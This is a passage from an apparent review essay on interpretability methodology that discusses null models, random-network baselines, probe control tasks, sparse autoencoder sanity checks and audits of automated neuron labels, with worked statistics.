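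Misrepresentation matters because it distinguishes representing something from merely carrying information about it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) observes that information is always true, whereas a representation may be false. Neuron 212 is active on a photograph of a salt flat. That activity carries true information that the ground is white, so the activations alone show no error. But if the network calls the photograph a ski slope, and lowering the neuron's activation corrects the answer, there is good reason to say that the neuron misrepresented salt as snow. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a small network whose task includes checking whether two faces have the same expression. When the relevant part represents two different expressions as the same, its error helps explain the network's wrong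 output.

Not all philosophers accept the third condition, misrepresentation. *Representation in large language models* includes conditions close to information and use but omits misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. Harding offers the three conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition, and allows the amount of evidence required to depend on what a researcher wants to explain.

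The tests are also hard to carry out exactly. Nobody can train a probe for every other property that an intervention might disturb. Patching between two inputs that differ only in the property being tested avoids some of this work, but such pairs are rare outside simple sentences. For example, a car park is brighter with snow than without it, so a patch between photographs of the two may transfer brightness as well. Harding adds that patching assumes the network represented the source input correctly, which is part of what the researcher is trying to find out.

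### Hypotheses that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, reach a similar position from scientific method. They argue that interpretability researchers rely too much on intuition and too little on hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. They show what they want by improving a bad hypothesis in steps:

1. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how networks function. No result could refute this, because "foundation" has no clear meaning.
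2. If selectivity is important, then networks should contain selective neurons. This could be false, but finding such neurons says little without knowing how many to expect by chance, or whether they could exist without being important.
3. If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, then ablating selective neurons should reduce accuracy.
4. If it is necessary in single neurons, then ablating a neuron selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects, and the loss should be greater for more selective neurons. If networks rely more on selectivity spread across neurons, then removing a curve direction that combines many neurons should do more damage than ablating single ones.

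The last version predicts which inputs the network will handle worse and by how much, and it includes a rival explanation that the same experiments could support. For neuron 212, it would predict a drop in performance on ski slopes and snowploughs and almost none on beaches.

However, falsifiability alone does not require intervention. New photographs could refute the hypothesis "Neuron 212 is active on snow and inactive otherwise," and half the labels that Sen Sarma and colleagues tested failed in this way. Leavitt and Morcos's objection to the second step is a better argument. Confirming that a selective unit exists does not show that it matters to the network, so it cannot support an explanation of what the network does.

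Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation removes a neuron after training has shaped the rest of the network around it. Ablation therefore cannot show whether the network needed to learn a selective neuron, or whether selectivity is sufficient for good performance. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that causal studies come closer to its standard than other interpretability work, but that most of them test weakly or moderately falsifiable hypotheses. It calls for stable units, predictable effects and clear criteria for success, which current causal methods often lack.

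### When a response is enough

One reply is that a response claim can be true and useful even when the use claim is false. Someone who wants to find the snowy pictures in an archive could use neuron 212 from copy B, since it detects snow just as well as the one in copy A. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a commercial example in which Goodfire used probes on sparse autoencoder features to detect personal data for Rakuten. For that purpose, the features have to respond to personal data, but the language model doesn't have to rely on them.

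Whether the model uses a unit matters a great deal to someone who wants to change the model. Huang and colleagues note that editing neurons the model does not use will have no effect on its behaviour. It also matters for explaining an answer, because a unit with no effect on the answer cannot be part of the explanation. The reply therefore succeeds as an argument against banning claims about what a unit responds to, but it does not show that the model uses the unit.

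Intervention also depends on response evidence. Suppose the network in the toy case multiplies its score by a third unit that equals 1 on every photograph. Ablating this unit reduces every "ski slope" score to zero, so the unit is necessary, but it carries no information about snow, which we can learn only by looking at its activations. Harding also suggests using probes to decide where to intervene, since testing every part of a large model would take too long.

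### States the network never enters

A more serious objection is that an intervention can put the network into a state that no input would produce. In the toy case, for example, real photographs give the two units the values (0, 0) or (1, 1), but setting a₁ to 0 on a snowy photograph gives (0, 1). The researcher cannot avoid this, because separating the effects of two units that always have the same value requires giving them different values. The unusual state is harmless here because the output is a simple sum, but in a deep network it could activate later units that play no part in the normal computation.

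*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. A network sorts inputs into classes A and B using four numbers, h₁ to h₄. Three units take these numbers as input, and the network outputs "A" if any of these units is active. One unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and replaces negative results with zero. It is never active on natural inputs, because the sum is 0 for class A and −1 or −2 for class B.

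An experimenter tries to turn a class B input, (0, 0, 1, 0), into class A by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The result is (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the silent unit's sum to 0.5. The network outputs "A", but through this normally silent unit, while the two units that normally produce the answer are both at zero.

Grant and colleagues show that several common intervention methods push activations outside their natural range or into unnatural combinations, and note that some experiments multiply a feature's activation by as much as 15. Whether this matters depends on the claim. A change that has no effect on later layers does not undermine a claim about the output. An unnatural change can still show that a unit is able to affect the output, but it is much weaker evidence that the unit does so on ordinary inputs.

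Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to know which interventions relied on them. The distance between an altered activation and the nearest natural one poorly predicted which successful interventions relied on these pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for one grammar task when Liu and Chen deliberately kept the search away from the model's main signal. Their check can miss pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range, so these figures do not establish how common the problem is.

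Using values that a unit takes on real inputs reduces the risk but does not remove it, as the state (0, 1) shows. Another risk is that a flexible enough search for a direction that makes an intervention succeed may find one whatever the network does. Grant and colleagues cite an argument that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful method could match any network to any proposed algorithm. A successful intervention is therefore better evidence if the same search fails on a network with random weights.

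## The case for requiring null models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* requires comparison with null models. Under this rule, a finding counts only if the same analysis does not also produce it on a system that lacks the mechanism. The rule applies to labels, probes and interventions, and it tests the researcher's whole procedure as well as the unit the procedure picked out.

### The salmon and the random network

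The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They analysed the scans with methods that were standard at the time, and parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotional situations. The methods tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions passed by chance.

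In place of the salmon, the paper tests a copy of the language model BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. The experiment runs 300 sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative, through this model and averages each layer's activations over the words of each sentence. It then finds the directions along which these averages vary most (their principal components) and correlates each one with the label. Some directions pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05, where p is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the direction and the label were unrelated. A probe given the same activations also predicts the label better than chance, even on sentences held out from its training.

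The correlations are probably luck, since the paper deliberately omits the correction for multiple tests and states that they would probably not survive it. But the probe succeeds because a network with random weights still produces different activations for "dreadful" and "delightful", and a probe can learn which activations go with which mark. The activations therefore carry information about sentiment, although the network has never learned to extract it.

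### Searching many units

The number of false findings to expect from luck is easy to work out. Suppose a researcher records 307,200 neurons, as many as Bills and colleagues labelled in GPT-2 XL, on 300 passages, half of which mention snow. Suppose also that none of the neurons has anything to do with snow. Each has a 5% chance of passing at p < 0.05, so she should expect to find

307,200 × 0.05 = 15,360

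"snow neurons". With 300 passages, a correlation of 0.113 in either direction is enough to pass.

The best of them will look much better than that. A correlation r on n inputs corresponds to a test statistic t, and the two are related by

r = t / √(n − 2 + t²)

In N independent tests of units unrelated to the concept, the smallest p-value has an even chance of falling below about 0.69/N, which is 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ here. With 300 passages, that p-value corresponds to t ≈ 4.82, or a correlation of about 0.27.

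The figure of 15,360 assumes only that the p-values are accurate, while 0.27 also assumes that the neurons vary independently and that their activations roughly follow a bell curve. Real neurons overlap in what they respond to, so searching them is much like searching a smaller number of independent neurons, which lowers the highest correlation expected by chance. Neurons that are inactive on nearly every passage break the bell-curve assumption, and for them 0.27 could be too high or too low.

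More data solves only part of the problem. With 30,000 passages, the highest correlation expected by chance falls to about 0.03, but 15,360 neurons still pass because the correlation needed to pass falls too. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The threshold becomes 0.05/307,200, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, and a neuron in the original, smaller sample then needs a correlation of about 0.30 to pass. This keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5%, but it misses real snow neurons with weaker correlations.

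A correction for multiple comparisons helps only if the researcher accounts for every neuron she examined. In circular analysis, she picks the neuron with the highest correlation on her 300 passages, then tests it on the same passages as if it were the only one she had considered. Its p-value is about two in a million, but its expected correlation on new passages is zero. *Dead Salmons* cites a 2009 critique by Vul and colleagues of neuroscience studies that made this mistake and so reported implausibly strong correlations between brain activity and behaviour.

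Circular analysis also affects genuine snow neurons, though less badly. Picking the highest score favours neurons that did well on those passages partly by chance, so the score overstates how well the chosen neuron will do on others. The same problem arises when a researcher writes a label after looking at the top twenty photographs and then counts how many of the twenty fit, because the label was written to fit them. Sen Sarma and colleagues avoided this by searching the web for new pictures.

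### Control tasks

The probe on random BERT still did well on new sentences because its success was not luck. A probe is a trained classifier, so its accuracy depends partly on what it has learned and partly on what the network has done with the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to separate these two contributions. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags. "Dog" might get tag 17 wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't help predict these random tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

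| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe is 0.1 points better than the linear one on real tags, but it does almost as well on random ones. Its 97.3% is therefore weak evidence that ELMo arranges words by part of speech. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on real and random tags its "selectivity", which is a different use of the word from the selectivity of a neuron. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse a conclusion. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate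 on the first layer simply because it makes individual words easier to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this kind of control looks nothing like language. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible strategy is to memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where two controls disagreed. Its probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison. It looked like the most selective when measured against a model with random weights. The paper's explanation is that random tags don't stop the activations from encoding the answer. If a network preserves the identity of each word, its activations already contain much of the information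 the control task requires, so a high score there isn't necessarily due to the probe.

A control works better when the researcher designs it around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using position alone. The control shuffles the real results among activations at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between the activations and the results. All 50 of the main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

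### Random networks as a baseline

The other approach is to keep the task and randomise the network. The researcher runs her whole analysis on the trained network, then repeats it on a number of null models, and computes

p = (1 + null results at least as strong) / (1 + null runs)

Suppose the best neuron in her trained network has a correlation of 0.45 with snow, and she repeats the search in 100 networks with random weights. If none of them contains a neuron that good, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If 30 of them do, p is 31/101, or about 0.31. The added 1 counts the trained network as one of the runs. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking, so it would have a 1 in 101 chance of coming first. Twenty null runs are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches the trained network, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

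Because each null run repeats the search, this test accounts for the number of neurons searched without a separate correction. Le and colleagues made an informal comparison of this kind by also running their search for a cat neuron on the untrained network. The best neuron there did little better than always answering "no cat", so luck in the search explains little of the cat neuron's accuracy.

*Dead Salmons* applies the test to three well-known kinds of probing result, with 100 random networks each time:

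- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted whether a film review was positive far better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on random networks, although the later layers were moving that way.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks.
- **The location of places in Pythia-160m.** Here the null models kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model first represents each token, and randomised the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end, whereas the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

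The comparison measures how much training has added to the information about parts of speech. Much of that information is already present in the embeddings and remains after passing through random layers, so the result does not mean that BERT's other layers lack it.

The Pythia test also shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of null model. Randomising the whole network would have credited the trained layers with geography that was already in the embeddings. Researchers can instead randomise a single block of layers, use a half-trained copy of the network, or rotate a layer's activations, as Bau and colleagues did when they mixed AlexNet's channels. Rotation preserves all the information in a layer, so it can test whether a concept lines up with individual neurons but not whether the layer contains the concept. *Dead Salmons* asks researchers to report which null they used. It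 exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses, and it treats passing a null-model test as a minimum requirement, because several incompatible explanations may all meet it.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, put sparse autoencoders to this test. They used the Pythia family of language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the activations of each model in several versions:

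- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before any training;
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread, either including or excluding the embeddings;
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

A language model then labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, and Heap and colleagues scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with highlighted words. In the largest Pythia, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while scores for the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found that scores separated trained from random weights in their one-layer model, so the overlap seems to grow with model size.

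The features themselves were less alike than their scores. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i in its top-activating examples. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one active equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later features respond to more abstract things. In the randomised models it stayed low, which means that most features were detectors for one word or a few.

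A feature that is active only on the word "span" is easy to label and score, because the label "the word 'span'" predicts its activity perfectly. The scoring test is working as intended, but it measures how predictable a feature is, not whether only a trained network would have it.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and trained the autoencoder normally. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse. They kept a trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. There were three baselines:

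- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions may move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).
- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that determine which inputs activate each feature are random and never change, although the activation threshold can.

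If the standard tests measure whether an autoencoder has learned the model's real features, the fully trained version should score much higher than the baselines, but in the headline results it did not. On interpretability, the baselines scored 0.87 and the trained autoencoder 0.90. On sparse probing, which measures how well the single best feature identifies a concept such as a profession or a language, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. On causal editing, they were 0.73 and 0.72. For this last test, an experimenter moves feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language.

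These figures flatter the baselines somewhat, because they take the best baseline for each test. The results for one common type of autoencoder, BatchTopK, show that no single baseline kept up throughout:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
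| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing scores also need a reference point. The score averages whether the target fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an edit that did nothing would fail the first part, pass the second, and score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore barely better than making no edit, while the soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 is a real match. In a later layer of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52, including the fully trained one, so the test could hardly distinguish them there.

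The soft-frozen decoder is the most troubling remaining baseline, and it is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of its 73,728 starting directions lying within the permitted range of a given true feature is practically zero. But a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a soft-frozen feature can end up much closer to a true feature than a random direction would typically be. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31, and at that setting the editing score was 0.68.

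In both frozen-decoder baselines, the encoder could learn which inputs should activate each feature, so their good interpretability scores are not evidence that random detectors look meaningful. The frozen-encoder baseline tests this, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Even so, many units whose response patterns come from random weights received plausible labels.

Across two models and several layers, the fully trained autoencoders scored significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and in 20 of 30 on causal editing, with three training runs each. The baselines did not quite match them overall, but the differences are small enough that a good score on these tests, reported without a baseline, gives little reason to think that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

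Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations, which they built in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features. About 20 features were active at a time, and some were far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them among the most common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well even when almost all of its features are wrong. The percentages may not carry over to real language models, because the artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text, and TopK's advantage disappeared on a real model.

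### Replies to the null results

Researchers who work on sparse autoencoders have mostly accepted the experiments and disputed what follows from them. One reply is that a random network is not empty. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a long list of concepts, most of them absent, and the columns of D are the directions that stand for them. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

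The same concepts are present in the same amounts, and only their directions have changed. Heap and colleagues make this argument, and find in small experiments that random networks may even make their input look sparser. On this view, the structure that an autoencoder finds in a random model is real and comes from language. Chess concepts such as a knight fork, unlike words, do not appear directly in the input. Heap and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

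Another reply is that an average can hide the features that matter. Suppose that labels for single-word features score 0.95 and labels for abstract ones score 0.85. A random network with only single-word features averages 0.95, and a trained network with equal numbers of both averages 0.90. The trained network scores lower even though only it has abstract features. In a LessWrong discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter noted that all three sample features Heap and colleagues printed from random models were single-word detectors. Another comment quoted Leo Gao, whose team had trained autoencoders on GPT-4. Gao blamed the evaluation methods and was willing to bet that features from random networks are much worse.

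*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives this complaint some support. Chanin checked the tests on artificial activations with known features, and included a perfect autoencoder built from those features. One standard test, of how well an autoencoder can remove a misleading association, ranked the perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. Sparse probing did better. Its scores rose with the autoencoder's true quality, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on concepts that the autoencoder could be expected to cover. But on its easiest version, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99, although their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A null model can match a trained one on such an insensitive test without being nearly as good.

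This defense of the autoencoders also weakens the evidence for them. If the tests can't be used to distinguish good features from bad, the high scores in earlier work were never strong support. Suppose labels pass a test 90% of the time when training has produced a unit's response, and 85% of the time on random networks. A pass then multiplies the odds that training was responsible by only about 1.06. Korznikov and colleagues draw a similarly limited conclusion, describing their results as a criticism of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

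A label can be correct even if the test behind it was weak. A feature in a random model that is active only on "span" does respond to "span", whether or not a null model contains the same feature. The rule in *Dead Salmons* is therefore too strict for claims about what a feature responds to, which fresh inputs can establish on their own. It is the right rule for the claim that a network has learned a concept, which is what most people take "neuron 212 represents snow" to mean. Snowy photographs tend to be bright, and some channel in an untrained image network probably responds to brightness, so the researcher needs to know how well the best such channel picks out snow before she credits training with any advantage neuron 212 has over it.

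## Do the strongest examples show what a unit responds to?

Nearly everyone who labels a unit starts from its top-activating examples, and the first disagreement between the views is over how far to trust those examples. The label "snow" may be wrong even as a description of what activates neuron 212, because the twenty photographs are only the ones that activate it most strongly, and images that activate it less may look quite different.

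### One neuron, several datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences in each of four datasets that most activated individual neurons in BERT. A neuron's top sentences in one dataset could share an obvious theme, as if the neuron encoded a single, simple concept, but its top sentences in another dataset had a different theme. Directions that combine many neurons produced the same illusion.

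Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. To see how the two could combine, suppose that sentences on the same subject get similar activations along some direction, and that a researcher has two datasets, an encyclopedia and a collection of questions from the web.

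| Subject | Activation | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Medical symptoms | 9 | Web questions |
| Music albums | 8 | Encyclopedia |
| Battles | 4 | Encyclopedia |
| Cooking | 3 | Web questions |
| Villages | 1 | Encyclopedia |

She finds twenty sentences about albums in the encyclopedia and twenty about symptoms in the web questions. However convincing each set looks, a shared theme among the top sentences is weak evidence that the direction stands for that theme, because some subject has to lie furthest along any direction, even one picked at random.

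Oikarinen and colleagues accept that the choice of dataset matters but suspect another cause: Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at highly activating inputs. The invented case supports their point, since checking encyclopedia sentences that activated the unit less strongly would have turned up battles and cast doubt on the label "albums" without a second dataset. But sampling the encyclopedia would never have revealed the symptoms, because it has no sentences about them. Sampling the whole range and changing the dataset catch different mistakes, so a careful researcher needs to do both.

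Changing the dataset also affects labels that come from a formula instead of someone's impression of the top examples. Network Dissection scores labels by intersection over union, with a cut-off of 0.04. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran the method twice on a network that classifies scenes, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, both parts of the Broden collection. Of the 123 neurons that they labelled both times, 60 received very different labels.

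| Neuron | Label from Pascal | Label from ADE20k |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | potted plant (0.194) | plant (0.082) |
| 435 | airplane (0.189) | runway (0.071) |
| 384 | bicycle (0.201) | washer (0.043) |
| 257 | bus (0.279) | tent (0.042) |
| 239 | horse (0.171) | pool table (0.069) |

When a neuron gets different labels from two datasets, the labels are sometimes related. "Plant" and "potted plant" mean nearly the same thing, and runways often appear with airplanes. "Pool table" and "horse" have no such obvious connection. The neuron might respond to both, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the label from one dataset usually scored below the cut-off on the other. They suspect the cause is the different mix of images in each dataset. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

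They found a similar problem with directions. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one direction on each of the two datasets to separate images with the concept from images without it. The directions did this well, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, which makes them nearly perpendicular. The phrase "the direction for ceilings" is therefore misleading, since two very different directions pick out ceilings about equally well.

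These results are evidence against blaming the BERT illusion on top examples alone, because intersection over union also penalises labels that are too broad. But they are not a clean test, because Network Dissection uses only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations and so also leaves most of the unit's range unexamined. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, so that the label is at least based on inputs like those the network learned from.

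### Below the top twenty

A unit's twenty strongest activations can all fit its label even when most of its activations don't. Suppose a researcher runs a million tokens through a language model. A unit is active on 2,000 of them, and the concept in its label occurs on 1,000, including 600 where the unit is active. If the twenty strongest activations are all among those 600, every top example fits the label, even though the concept is absent from the other 1,400 tokens where the unit is active.

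| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 600 / 2,000 | 0.30 |
| Precision | 600 / 1,000 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 2 × 600 / (2,000 + 1,000) | 0.40 |
| Intersection over union | 600 / 2,400 | 0.25 |

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low if either is low. The recall of 0.30 means that 70% of the tokens that activate the unit don't fit the label. Among the top twenty alone, recall is 1. The researcher would have seen the problem if she had drawn twenty active tokens at random. She would expect six to fit the label, and the chance of all twenty fitting is about 1 in 29 billion.

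Counting tokens treats a weak activation the same as a strong one, which may exaggerate the problem. If the 600 tokens that fit the label have an average activation of 5 and the other 1,400 have an average of 1, the label covers 3,000 of the 4,400 total, or 68%. This share is a better guide to how much of the neuron's effect the label accounts for, because a neuron's direct contribution to the next layer is its activation multiplied by a weight. The nearest thing to a real measurement comes from the neuron whose images Cammarata sorted by hand, where curves and imperfect curves contributed 55% of the activity. Even a measured share is only a guide, because later neurons have their own thresholds, and a weak signal may have no effect on them or may be needed to activate them.

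Precision and recall swap if the unit is treated as the detector and the concept as the truth, instead of the other way round. Under that convention, which some earlier work on neurons uses, 0.30 is the precision and 0.60 is the recall. Neither score is enough by itself. For the neuron in the six-picture example, which is active only on pets, "animal" has perfect recall and "cat" has perfect precision, but both labels are wrong. Intersection over union is 0.5 for "animal", 0.33 for "cat", 0.67 for "dog" and 1 only for "pet".

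### An audit of the best labels

GPT-4's labels for the neurons of GPT-2 XL offered a chance to measure these errors on a large scale. Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons at random from the 1,700 or so whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in simulation, so they were auditing some of the project's best work. They looked for two kinds of error:

- **Predicted activity that does not occur.** GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence. Huang and colleagues then checked whether the neuron was active on it.
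- **Activity that the label does not predict.** They searched a large body of text for strings on which the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fitted the label.

They also checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid and excluded the rest. On average, the labels had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. This means that the neurons did not activate on about a third of the text their labels described, and that half of the text that did activate them did not fit the labels.

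One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not in a sentence that began with "Thursday". It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another neuron, labelled "reflexive pronouns", was active on "themselves" but not on "herself".

Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so GPT-4's labels do carry information. The audit was also strict in one respect, because it counted any activation above zero as activity. A higher threshold would probably have raised recall, by excluding faint responses to unrelated text, but lowered precision. Still, anyone using these labels to find every neuron that responds to Thursdays, or to predict a given neuron's activity, would often be wrong.

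Huang and colleagues tested whether several neurons with similar labels jointly cover what one of them misses by training a probe to combine the neurons' activations. F1 rose to 0.73 with 16 neurons whose labels were close in meaning, compared with 0.69 for 16 random neurons, so most of the improvement came from giving the probe more neurons.

Among the 300 neurons, a label's simulation score did not predict its F1 (the correlation was −0.1). All 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow would weaken any correlation, but the score is still little help in choosing among the top-scoring labels.

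Huang and colleagues show how a bad label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", which has a precision of 0.5 if the two years are tested equally often. The simulation score used ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The error can show up only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If a fraction p of all passages do, the chance of that is

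1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

For a year that appears in one passage in a thousand, the error goes unnoticed 99.5% of the time.

### Scores that fall when the label gets worse

Oikarinen and colleagues built two general tests for this kind of failure. Both start with a correct label, or at least the best available, and a record of which inputs fit it. The missing-labels test randomly deletes half of the inputs from that record, which mimics a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test randomly adds inputs until the record is twice as long, which mimics a label that is too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests.

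They ran the tests on units from image and language models, and on ideal units whose activity matches the label exactly. To pass, a score had to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in every version of the tests. These are the results on real units for six of the 18 scores:

| Score | Fell when labels were missing (% of units) | Fell with extra labels (% of units) |
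|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0 |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 |
| Intersection over union | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 |

The five scores that passed were Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how precision changes with recall.

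Most of the failures happen because concepts are rare. In the example with a million tokens, the label is wrong on 1,800 of them, so its accuracy is 99.82%. A label that predicted no activity anywhere would be wrong on about 2,000, for an accuracy of 99.80%. Both accuracies are high because nearly all the tokens neither fit the label nor activate the unit.

Correlation passes when it is computed over all inputs, but it is less reliable on a sample that combines top-activating inputs with random ones. Bills and colleagues sampled passages this way, as did Bricken and colleagues when they scored their features. Like recall, the top half of the sample can show only whether the label covers the strongest activations. The random half should expose labels that are too broad, but it seldom contains an input that the label wrongly covers. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the top 0.2%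 and 25 at random. If the label wrongly covers one input in 500, the random half contains none of these inputs about 95% of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why labels with high simulation scores did so poorly in the audit by Huang and colleagues.

Tests on new pictures of whatever the label names have the opposite bias. If a researcher collects new photographs of snow and neuron 212 is active on most of them, she has measured precision, but the label "snowy mountain" might score just as well on this test as "snow". She can fix this by combining the two kinds of test, as Huang and colleagues did.

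A score that passes both tests may still be poor, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the scores on units with known labels. Most were output neurons of image classifiers, which each stand for one category. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct pairs of neuron and label above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives close to 0. Correlation reached 0.88 and cosine similarity 0.87, while recall reached 0.67 and correlation with top-and-random sampling 0.66. This is weaker evidence than the two tests because output neurons may match single concepts more closely than neurons in the middle of a network do.

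### What people learn from the pictures

A researcher might reply that she never meant to rely on a short label, because she may learn more from the pictures than she can put into words. This is part of the appeal of feature visualizations, the computer-adjusted images used in one of the seven arguments for curve detectors. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include the rest of the dog, so they cannot show whether a unit responds to the eye or to the rest of the dog, but a synthetic image might contain only the eye.

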